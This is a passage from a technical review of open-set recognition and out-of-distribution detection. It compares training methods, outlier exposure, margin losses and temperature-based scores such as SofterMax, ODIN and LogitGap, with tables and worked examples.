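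| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, but the ratio between their gains varied widely. The first change added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC, about seven times as much AUROC per point of accuracy as the first change. If accuracy itself caused better rejection, one would expect a steadier ratio. It seems more likely that the training changes improved the features, which helped with both classification and rejection.

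Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why more accurate networks detect unknown classes better. Such networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unknown class. But calibration describes only known classes. Whatever the cause, the correlation is useful in practice because the same training improved both accuracy and detection.

### The maximum-logit score

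Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so Vaze and colleagues propose using the largest logit as the score instead. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of −4, −6 and −7, but a threshold on the largest logit can separate them because it is 4 for the first input and −4 for the second.

They expect unknown images to have lower logits because of how training affects the length of the feature vector h. In a last layer without bias terms, each logit is w · h, where w is the weight vector for a class, so logits scale with the length of h. For an easy cat picture, lengthening h increases the lead of the "cat" logit and lowers the loss. For a picture that the network may get wrong, a long h risks a confident mistake, so training keeps it short. Unknown images may resemble these uncertain pictures and so have short feature vectors too. In a network trained on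 six CIFAR-10 classes, the average feature length started out about the same for known and unknown classes, then grew much more for the known ones.

The table shows AUROC in percent. ARPL+CS is the version of ARPL that also trains on generated "confusing" examples. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, four CIFAR-10 classes are known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes are unknown.

| Test | Softmax, earlier published result | Softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training | ARPL+CS, published | ARPL+CS, better training |
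|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |

Better training added 13.9 points to the softmax baseline on average, and switching to the maximum logit added another 1.7. With equally good training, the maximum logit and ARPL+CS were practically tied. Much of the apparent progress of specialised methods had therefore come from comparing them with a badly trained baseline, whose networks had made only 30 passes through the data.

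A classifier's accuracy also does not determine how well it rejects unknown classes. Replacing confidence with the maximum logit raised AUROC by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 without changing any predicted label. On a test with bird species, ARPL and the maximum-logit classifier had almost the same accuracy, 85.9% and 86.2%, but their AUROCs on the easier unknown species were 83.5% and 88.3%.

Rejecting unknown classes still produces many errors with a good classifier, and far more with a weak one. On the hard ImageNet classes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 72.8%, slightly below ARPL's 74.0%. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, seizure-type classifiers were right only 55–74% of the time on known types. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 55%, close to chance. The energy score, which like the maximum logit uses the overall level of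 the logits, reached 64%.

More recent work partly supports the link between accuracy and rejection. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found this link among classifiers that match images to written labels, but no clear link among object detectors. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) tested systems that learn to recognise actions in video from a few examples. Ordinary softmax training was competitive, and the more accurate system was also better at rejection. Normalising the logits with softmax made rejection worse.

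### Training on examples to reject

Dhamija and colleagues had earlier noticed that unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, and they designed training to exaggerate the difference. They use background examples from classes the network does not need to recognise, such as letters for a digit classifier, and train the network to assign equal probability to every known class when given one. If the background examples had a class of their own, training would have to gather them all into one region of feature space, however different they are.

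Their entropic open-set loss for an input x is

J_E(x) = −log p_c, if x is a known example of class c

J_E(x) = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K), if x is a background example

The first line is the usual loss. The second is smallest when all K probabilities equal 1/K. With three classes, a background example with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a loss of 1.84, while one with equal logits has the minimum loss of 1.10.

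Equal logits are not quite enough. If the last layer has no constants, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero. But a long feature vector at right angles to all the class weights also gives equal logits, and a slight turn of that vector could make the network confident. The objectosphere loss therefore also controls the length of the features:

J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)², if x is a known example

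J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ‖h‖², if x is a background example

Here ξ is the target minimum length for known examples, and λ weights the penalty. With ξ = 10, a known example of length 8 adds 4λ to the loss, a known example of length 12 adds nothing, and a background example of length 3 adds 9λ. Dhamija and colleagues prove that for background examples this loss has only one minimum, at h = 0.

The losses were tested first on a digit classifier with Latin letters as background, then on a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of the CIFAR-100 categories as background. The table shows the percentage of known inputs that each network accepted and labelled correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown inputs.

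| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | Letters in varied fonts | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

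The objectosphere loss produced a large gain on Devanagari characters. Ordinary training gave known digits an average feature length of 95 and Devanagari characters 32, while the objectosphere loss gave them 77 and 2. However, the digit network represented each image with only two features so that its feature space could be plotted, and the gains on photographs were much smaller. Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length improved the results on photographs, raising one score from 36.0 to 43.3 and another from 50.7 to 54.5.

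These networks still reject inputs by a threshold on softmax probabilities. SofterMax could set those thresholds, so better training is not strictly an alternative to it.

### Outlier exposure and recalibrated labels

Outlier exposure, introduced by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known form of this idea. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning an existing classifier without changing its list of outputs. Its training objective is

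average of −log p_c over known examples + α · average of KL(U‖p) over outliers

where U gives each class a probability of 1/K, and KL measures how far the network's probabilities p are from U. Written out, KL(U‖p) is the background term of the entropic loss minus log K. Because log K is constant, both penalties push the network in the same direction.

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to giving outliers even targets. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but if the known classes are cat, dog and truck, an even target teaches the network to ignore this. Their method replaces the target with the network's prediction, softened by a learned temperature. For an outlier with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives targets of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 instead of a third each. A second term pushes these softened predictions towards even probabilities. The method uses the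 temperature only during training.

The table shows FPR95 in percent, so lower is better. All the methods score inputs by confidence and use the same kind of network. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Recalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
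| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut FPR95 for near unknowns by more than half, while accuracy on known classes fell from 95.1% to 94.6%. Rejection can therefore improve a lot without any gain in accuracy.

The recalibrated labels improved on outlier exposure in every row, though usually by less than three points. Using a temperature may matter more than learning its value. On far unknowns for CIFAR-100, where the gain was largest, a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 46.3% and the learned temperature gave 46.1%. Results with the fixed temperature varied widely between runs, however.

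On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure hardly changed FPR95 for far unknowns, and it lowered AUROC from 90.1% to 88.2%. Recalibration brought AUROC back only to 89.2%, so an ordinary classifier still separated far unknowns from known classes best.

### Margin losses and synthetic unknowns for text

Training can also shape the features using known classes alone. Ordinary softmax training is nearly satisfied once the correct class is clearly ahead, even if the examples of a class remain scattered. A margin loss demands a larger lead. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, used one that compares the directions of vectors. Let cos θ_j be the cosine of the angle between an example's features and the weights of class j. For an example of class y, the loss is

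−log { exp(s · (cos θ_y − m)) / [exp(s · (cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s · cos θ_j)] }

with a scale s of 30 and a margin m of 0.35. Suppose there are two classes and a request to play music has a cosine of 0.8 with "play music" and 0.5 with "book restaurant". Without the margin its loss is about 0.0001, so training would leave it alone. With the margin, the correct class counts as only 0.45, the loss is 1.70, and training keeps moving the example towards its class.

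Lin and Xu then applied the local outlier factor (LOF) to the features. The next table shows F1 for the unknown class, in percent. It also includes their later method, SMDN, which combines LOF with SofterMax and leaves ordinary training unchanged.

| Test | LOF, ordinary training | LOF, margin loss | SMDN, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% known | 76.0 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SNIPS, 50% known | 69.4 | 84.1 | 73.0 |
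| SNIPS, 75% known | 65.8 | 78.8 | 71.0 |
| ATIS, 25% known | 67.3 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| ATIS, 50% known | 61.8 | 63.4 | 66.6 |
| ATIS, 75% known | 38.9 | 39.6 | 41.7 |

The margin loss helped in every setting, but adding SofterMax helped more in four of the six. The margin loss helped far more than SofterMax on SNIPS when at least half of the intents were known. Lin and Xu suggest that SNIPS intents are so different from each other that ordinary training separates them only crudely, which leaves more room for improvement. ATIS intents, by contrast, all concern air travel, and unknown ones overlap with known ones in meaning.

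Another option is to create artificial examples of unknown classes. Mixing the text of two sentences rarely produces a valid sentence, so *Learning to Classify Open Intent via Soft Labeling and Manifold Mixup* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mixes the internal vectors that BERT computes for requests with different intents. It labels each mixture "unknown" and trains a classifier with one extra class. It also changes the targets for real examples, giving 0.7 to the correct intent and 0.3 to "unknown".

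With BERT on requests covering 150 intents, this method reached a macro-F1 of 80.0% when a quarter of the intents were known, compared with 77.2% for ADB, which fits a ball around each class. Most of the benefit came from the changed targets. Without the mixtures, macro-F1 was 80.3%, although overall accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.8%. Macro-F1 was 74.8% without the changed targets and 37.3% without either. The mixtures need to be far from real examples. When Cheng and colleagues drew mixing proportions that usually left one request dominant, macro-F1 fell to 15.1%.

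On SNIPS, Cheng and colleagues' F1 for the unknown class fell from 79.7% to 75.1% and then 69.7% as the share of known intents rose. SMDN's scores were almost the same, although it used an older and weaker network. On ATIS with half or more of the intents known, Cheng and colleagues scored much higher than SMDN, at 85.7% and 79.8%. Different choices of known intents may explain part of that gap, because Lin and Xu favoured common ones.

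### Thresholded softmax on pretrained models

BERT and its successors learn from large collections of text before they are trained on a list of intents. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, compared several of the methods above with their own. Their method uses MiniLM, a small pretrained language model, without training its features further. The method divides each known intent into two clusters and rejects a request that lies too far from every cluster. The table shows F1 for the unknown class, in percent.

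| Test | Softmax | DOC | Margin loss with LOF | ADB | MiniLM clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 intents, 25% known | 59.3 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 95.0 |
| 150 intents, 75% known | 63.9 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Stack Overflow, 25% known | 11.7 | 62.5 | 36.9 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Stack Overflow, 75% known | 37.9 | 65.3 | 34.4 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Banking, 25% known | 39.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 85.1 | 94.0 |
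| Banking, 75% known | 46.1 | 63.5 | 50.6 | 67.3 | 86.5 |

Plain softmax is no longer competitive on these tests, but class thresholds do better. DOC beat the margin loss in six of the nine settings that Xu and colleagues tested, and it was within two points of ADB on the 150 intents. None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons discussed here includes SofterMax, so how well it works with pretrained models is still an open question. The weak results for softmax, which Zou and colleagues ran with a fixed threshold of 0.5, don't answer that question.

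For the MiniLM result, Xu and colleagues used some unknown intents to choose the width of the boundaries. The system also did poorly on known intents, with an average F1 of 66.3%, against 87.9% for DOC, on the 150-intent test with three quarters of the intents known. Still, its success at rejection suggests that general pre-training can supply good features without task-specific training.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests the same thing. Their method trains BERT to draw examples of the same class together, then fits an ellipsoid around each class using synthetic unknowns. When they used ordinary softmax training for the features instead, macro-F1 on the 150 intents fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The choice of training loss may matter less with a pretrained network than it did with Lin and Xu's older network.

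Larger models have not always done better. Zou and colleagues asked the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to choose a banking intent or answer "unknown", with a quarter of the intents known. Its macro-F1 was 38.0%, rising to 45.1% after fine-tuning on the known intents. BERT scored 50.7% with a softmax threshold of 0.5 and 77.8% with ellipsoids. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

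Fine-tuning on known intents alone gives a model no examples where "unknown" is the right answer. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) creates such examples by pairing a real request with a list of intents that omits the correct one, and trains a language model to answer that the request is out of scope. An ordinary classifier handles most confident cases itself and sends only uncertain requests to the language model, so any request it misclassifies with high confidence would never get there.

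Softmax confidence is more competitive on images. In Huo's comparison with newer scores on wildlife photographs, it reached an AUROC of 93.1% on African species, against 94.2% for the best method, PostMax. On Swedish species, softmax confidence reached 91.2%, well below the best method's 97.8%, but PostMax fell to 80.6%. Wan and colleagues tested five methods that change training without using outliers. With ImageNet-200, all five had a worse (higher) FPR95 than ordinary softmax on near unknowns, but did better than it on far ones.

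Vision-language models complicate the question because they can compare an image with any written label. A model may recognise a fox even if "fox" is missing from the user's list. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore tests whether a model recognises a given concept in a given image, instead of whether the concept is on a list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* found that longer lists made both classification and rejection worse, which counts against trying to avoid unknown classes by listing every noun.

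### Does training on some unknowns help with others?

The main objection to training on outliers is that nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier might be given. As *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues, the benefit depends on how representative the outliers are, and training can bias a network towards the kinds in the training set. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that a network may learn superficial differences between two collections of images instead of differences between classes.

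Several results support this. Dhamija and colleagues found that the entropic loss made the CIFAR-10 classifier worse than ordinary softmax at rejecting house numbers, at all four levels of strictness they reported. They also found that training a digit classifier on letters helped it reject photographs, but training it on photographs did not help it reject letters. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier reject most kinds of unknown class but not handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than ten points on known classes whose images had changed in style or quality.

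Some of the best results for outlier exposure may be partly due to a favourable choice of outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure cut FPR95 by 24 points for near unknowns but by only 4 for far ones. Wan and colleagues took the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, and one of the near tests used different classes from the same dataset.

Defenders can reply that outliers need not cover every unknown class to be useful. Letters did help with Devanagari characters that the network had never seen. The asymmetry between letters and photographs also suggests training on outliers that closely resemble the known classes and expecting the network to reject easier ones too. *RODEO* (2025) supports this with a comparison of outliers used to train detectors of abnormal images. For head CT scans, AUROC was 59.0% with random noise, 61.8% with ImageNet photographs and 87.3% with outliers adapted to the scans. For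 CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs were already suitable, and adapting the outliers added only 0.1 points.

The more closely a collection of outliers resembles the known classes, the more likely it is to contain examples of those classes. Training on these examples teaches the network to be unsure about inputs it should accept. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) report in *Taylor Outlier Exposure* that this contamination generally harms both training and detection, and they changed the penalty to limit the harm.

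## Whether softening changes which inputs are rejected

A temperature leaves the trained network unchanged, so it cannot move foxes further from dogs in feature space, as better training might. It can still change which inputs a classifier rejects, either by changing how they rank by confidence or by changing where the threshold falls in that ranking. Only a new ranking can separate known inputs from unknown ones any better, and adjusting the threshold directly would achieve the second effect without a temperature.

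### Two known classes

With two known classes, confidence depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−g / T)]

With two classes, softmax confidence rises with the gap g between the logits at every temperature T. At T = 1, confidence is 0.953 for an input with a gap of 3 and 0.881 for one with a gap of 2. At T = 1,000, the values are 0.50075 and 0.50050. Softening keeps the inputs in the same order, so a threshold on the original confidence can reject the same inputs as any threshold on the softened confidence.

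Lin and Xu's largest gain from softening, 6.0 points of F1 on SNIPS, came with a quarter of the intents known, which leaves at most two known classes. With so few classes, softening could not have improved the ranking of inputs, so the gain must have come from where SofterMax set its thresholds, apart from any chance differences between runs.

### Three or more known classes

Suppose a classifier has three known classes. Input A's other two logits lie 2 and 10 below its top logit, and input B's both lie 3 below. The classifier is more confident on B at T = 1 (0.909 versus 0.881) but more confident on A at T = 1.5 (0.791 versus 0.787).

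The order changes because B has two close rivals to its top class and A has only one. At T = 1, A's close rival adds exp(−2), or 0.135, to the softmax denominator, and its distant rival adds almost nothing. B's two rivals add 0.050 each, or 0.100 together. At T = 1.5, A's total rises to 0.265, but B's rises more, to 0.271.

One can follow this change by asking how large the gaps would have to be, if they were all equal, to give an input the confidence it has. For gaps g₁ to g_{K−1}, this effective gap is

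G_T = −T · log{ [exp(−g₁/T) + … + exp(−g_{K−1}/T)] / (K − 1) }

At any one temperature, an input with a larger effective gap has higher confidence.

| Temperature | Effective gap of A | Effective gap of B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 3.00 |
| 1.4 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 5.22 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.99 | 3.00 |

At very low temperatures, the confidence ranking of inputs depends on the gap between each input's largest and second-largest logits. At very high temperatures, it depends on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, which is 6 for A and 3 for B. A and B swap places in the ranking at a temperature of about 1.45.

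The formula also limits how much a mild temperature can reorder inputs. Raising the temperature from 1 to T adds between zero and (T − 1) · log(K − 1) to an input's effective gap. Two inputs can therefore change places only if their effective gaps at T = 1 differ by less than that amount. At T = 1.4 the limit is zero for two classes, 0.28 for three, 0.88 for ten and 2.0 for 150. SofterMax's temperatures of 1.27 to 1.49 can thus reorder only near ties when there are few known classes, but can reorder inputs whose gaps differ by more when there are many.

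### Refitted thresholds can loosen or tighten

Lin and Xu describe SofterMax as softening the probabilities and then tightening the decision boundary. But the thresholds it fits after softening can be looser than those it would fit without softening.

Suppose a class has four known examples. In each, the two other logits are equal, and they trail the top one by 8, 6, 5 and 4 respectively. At T = 1, the confidences are 0.999, 0.995, 0.987 and 0.965, and the threshold, set at the mean minus two standard deviations, is 0.960. At T = 1.4, the confidences are 0.993, 0.973, 0.947 and 0.897, and the threshold is 0.880.

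A new input with gaps of 4.0 and 3.7 has a confidence of 0.959 at T = 1, just below the threshold for that temperature, and 0.886 at T = 1.4, just above the threshold for that one. SofterMax would therefore reject this input without softening and accept it with softening.

The input's place in the ranking hardly changed. Its effective gap is 3.84 at both temperatures, but the effective gap needed to pass the threshold fell from 3.86 to 3.76, so the input now passes. The threshold is set two standard deviations below the mean confidence of the known examples, and it can change its place in the ranking because softening rescales confidence nonlinearly. Here, softening spread out confidences that had bunched up near 1, which moved the threshold further down the ranking. This can also happen with two classes, where softening cannot change the ranking at all.

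The threshold can also move the other way. If the gaps of the four known examples are 8, 8, 8 and 1, the threshold at T = 1 is 0.527, so an input with two gaps of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.552 passes. At T = 1.4 the formula gives a threshold of 0.449, which SofterMax raises to its minimum of 0.5. The input's confidence is now 0.487, so SofterMax rejects it.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the known examples' scores would avoid these shifts. A threshold that accepts the top 95% of a class's examples accepts the same ones after any rescaling that preserves their order. With this kind of threshold and two known classes, softening would not change which inputs are rejected.

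### How ODIN works

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, the method that made temperature popular for rejection. ODIN was built to improve the ranking, and it combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. Like SofterMax, it works on an already trained network.

ODIN first computes the softened confidence S(x; T) of an image x. It then nudges every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises that confidence:

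x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, which measures how the log of the confidence changes with each pixel. ODIN computes the softened confidence of the altered image x̃ and rejects the input if that confidence is at or below a threshold, using the same threshold for every class. The label still comes from the original image.

The nudge raises the log of the confidence by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tends to be larger for known images than for unknown ones with the same confidence, so the nudge tends to raise the confidence of known images more. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The nudge has no direct equivalent for voice assistant requests, because words do not change by small amounts.

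Their explanation of the temperature starts from two averages over the K − 1 classes that are not the top one. U₁ is the average gap to the top logit, and U₂ is the average squared gap. When T is large compared with the gaps, each exp(−g/T) is close to 1 − g/T + g²/(2T²), so

S ≈ 1 / [K − ((K − 1)/T) · (U₁ − U₂/(2T))]

Confidence therefore rises with U₁ and falls with U₂. For input A, U₁ is 6 and U₂ is (2² + 10²)/2 = 52. For input B, U₁ is 3 and U₂ is 9. At T = 10, the quantity U₁ − U₂/(2T) is 3.4 for A and 2.55 for B. At T = 1,000, it is 5.97 for A and 3.00 for B, almost the same as U₁.

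Liang, Li and Srikant observed that known images tended to have a larger U₁. Among images with the same U₁, known ones also tended to have a larger U₂, meaning that their other logits were more spread out. For example, a photo of a dog gave a fairly high logit for "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". An image from outside the known classes could have one large logit and similar values for all the others. A larger U₂ lowers confidence, so it penalizes the known images, which the classifier should accept. A high temperature removes this penalty.

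They also proved that the effect levels off. As T grows,

T · (K − 1/S) → (K − 1) · U₁

so a threshold on confidence turns into a threshold on the average gap. The share of unknown images accepted at a fixed acceptance rate for known ones then settles at a constant. In their experiments, raising T above about 100 made little further difference.

The average gap still depends only on differences between logits, so no temperature can recover the overall logit level that the maximum-logit score uses. However, the average gap is proportional to the largest logit minus the mean of all the logits, so the two scores rank inputs identically if that mean is the same for every input.

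### What the temperature contributed

In 2017, ODIN greatly improved on plain softmax confidence. With cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as unknowns, it lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 67.8% to 17.3% for one trained on CIFAR-100. It lowered FPR95 for every combination of CIFAR-trained network and set of unknown images tested, although its settings were tuned on a sample from each set of unknowns.

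These figures combine the effects of temperature and perturbation, but another experiment lets us separate them. Liang, Li and Srikant also applied the settings chosen on each unknown dataset to all the others. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the best settings on cropped scenes from the LSUN collection were a temperature of 1,000 and no perturbation, so the results with these settings show the effect of temperature alone. The table compares their FPR95, in percent, with that of the settings chosen on cropped Tiny ImageNet, which combine the same temperature with a perturbation.

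| Network and unknown images | Plain softmax | Temperature alone | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet (cropped) | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| DenseNet, LSUN (cropped) | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| DenseNet, LSUN (resized) | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet, iSUN scenes | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet (cropped) | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
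| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| Wide ResNet, LSUN (cropped) | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 |
| Wide ResNet, LSUN (resized) | 35.0 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| Wide ResNet, iSUN scenes | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.8 |

Temperature alone produced most of the improvement. On average it cut FPR95 by 27 points for the DenseNet and 12 for the Wide ResNet, and the perturbation cut it by another 3 or 4. FPR95 depends only on the ranking, not on the chosen threshold, so the high temperature improved the ranking on these images.

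In other tests, ODIN's improvement came entirely from perturbing the input. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and random noise as the unknown input, the best temperature was 1, which means no softening. ODIN still cut FPR95 from 88.3% to 0.5% for one kind of noise and from 95.4% to 0.2% for another. The best temperature was also 1 when the unknowns were classes held out from CIFAR-100 itself, but there ODIN helped only slightly.

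### A temperature of 1.4 and a temperature of 1,000

SofterMax and ODIN both divide the logits by a temperature above 1. SofterMax fits its temperature to known examples so that the output remains a believable probability. ODIN uses a temperature so high that the confidences are useful only for ranking inputs. At T = 1,000, for example, inputs A and B have confidences of 0.3347 and 0.3340.

The explanation of ODIN's temperature doesn't apply to SofterMax, because the expansion requires T to be large compared with the gaps, and a confident classifier's gaps are typically several times larger than T = 1.4. For input A at this temperature, U₁ − U₂/(2T) is −12.6, although the effective gap is 2.97. Confidence still depends mostly on the closest competing classes, and little on the average gap.

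SofterMax could not simply adopt ODIN's temperature either. With three or more known classes, every confidence at T = 1,000 is far below 0.5 unless the gaps are enormous, so the minimum threshold of 0.5 would reject everything. Even the clearest of the four known examples above, with two gaps of 8, drops below 0.5 once T exceeds 11.5. Using ODIN's temperature would require removing the minimum and setting the thresholds from the known scores alone.

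ODIN's large gains were also on images. Yilmaz and Toraman used the same temperature on user requests and found a gain of about one point in AUROC, which suggests that reordering helps less on dialogue data.

A temperature that varies from input to input can change the ranking of inputs by confidence even with two classes. An input with a logit gap of 4 and a temperature of 2 gets lower confidence than one with a gap of 3 and a temperature of 1. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) built this idea into training in *Generalized ODIN*, where each logit is a class score divided by a learned number that depends on the input.

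Hsu and colleagues traced overconfidence to the assumption that every input belongs to a known class, which also caused Chow's rule to fail in the fox example. They hoped the class score would learn to behave like the probability that an input is familiar and belongs to the class, and the divisor like the probability that it is familiar. They used either the score or the divisor by itself to detect unknown inputs. In many of their experiments, the divisor detected them much better than the baselines did, which suggests that it had learned more than a scale. But their method requires training a new network, so it offers little support for softening an existing one.

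### LogitGap and its theorem

If a very high temperature amounts to ranking by the average gap, one can compute that gap directly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a score called LogitGap. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 9.0 for known images and the others averaged −0.1. For photographs of house numbers, which were unknown to the network, the averages were 5.5 and 0.8. The lower largest logit and the higher remaining logits both make the gap smaller for unknown images.

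Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap's FPR95 is no higher than that of softened softmax if the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). The theorem applies to logits between −1 and 1, the range of the similarity scores produced by CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample has three classes, for which the theorem requires a temperature above 4, and sets T to 5. Every known input has logits of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and every unknown input has 1, 0.9 and −1. The confidences are 0.379 for the known inputs and 0.377 for the unknown ones, so a threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly. But the average gaps are 1 for the known inputs and 1.05 for the unknown ones, so any LogitGap threshold that accepts the known inputs also accepts all the unknown ones. The published proof ends with a condition on the two thresholds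 that no logits in this range can satisfy.

Liang, Hou and colleagues add that LogitGap's advantage grows with the temperature. ODIN's limit implies the opposite, because softened softmax and the average gap rank inputs the same way once the temperature is high enough. LogitGap also doesn't recover the overall level of the logits. To show what softmax loses, they give two sets of logits that both have a highest softmax probability of 0.70, but the average gaps are also nearly the same, at 1.540 and 1.543.

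Unlike the score in the theorem, the tested score averages the gaps over only the largest logits, by default the top 20% of classes, because the lowest logits mostly add noise. With CLIP and the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, this version had an average FPR95 of 75.2% on three sets of unknown images, compared with 78.8% for softmax. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, results were best when the score used between 20% and 50% of the logits, and got worse toward either the runner-up gap alone or the average over all the gaps.

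### The same network with and without softening

The LogitGap experiments compare ODIN with plain softmax on a single ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Unknown images | Plain softmax | Maximum logit | ODIN | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 49.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.3 | 56.1 | 75.3 | 39.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 23.6 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
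| House numbers | 25.8 | 35.1 | 68.6 | 25.4 |
| Textures | 35.0 | 51.7 | 67.7 | 33.0 |
| Places | 42.3 | 54.8 | 70.4 | 39.4 |

Here ODIN had a much worse FPR95 than plain softmax on five of the six datasets and about the same on the sixth, the reverse of the 2017 results. Average AUROC fell less, from 89.8% to 86.3%. FPR95 depends on the 5% of known images with the lowest scores, so ODIN seems to have mainly worsened the scores of the known images that were hardest for the network.

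The comparison does not show how much of the harm came from temperature and how much from perturbation. The maximum logit also had a higher FPR95 than softmax on all six datasets, which suggests that giving less weight to the closest competing classes was itself harmful for this network. LogitGap did best, and with ten classes its 20% rule keeps only two logits. If Liang, Hou and colleagues applied that rule here, the best score was the gap between the two largest logits. Softmax ranks inputs the same way when the temperature is close to zero, so in that case this network would have benefited from sharpening instead of softening.

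Two studies from 2026 fit temperatures as SofterMax does, but they provide limited evidence about rejection. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compared versions of an image classifier with and without a fitted temperature. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.833 with the fitted temperature and 0.820 without it. With three training runs of each version, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

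The difference probably doesn't reflect softening. Ray and Srivastava retrained the network for each version, and their score for unknown inputs uses its own fixed temperature of 0.1, so a temperature fitted after training doesn't affect it. They conclude that temperature scaling alone does not improve out-of-distribution detection, but their main comparison doesn't include an unscaled softmax score for the same network.

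In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a fitted temperature to networks without retraining them. For a simple classifier of ultrasound images, expected calibration error fell from 7.8% to 3.1% on one dataset and from 1.7% to 0.9% on another, and no predicted label changed. They note that scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, so they evaluated scaled and unscaled scores separately.

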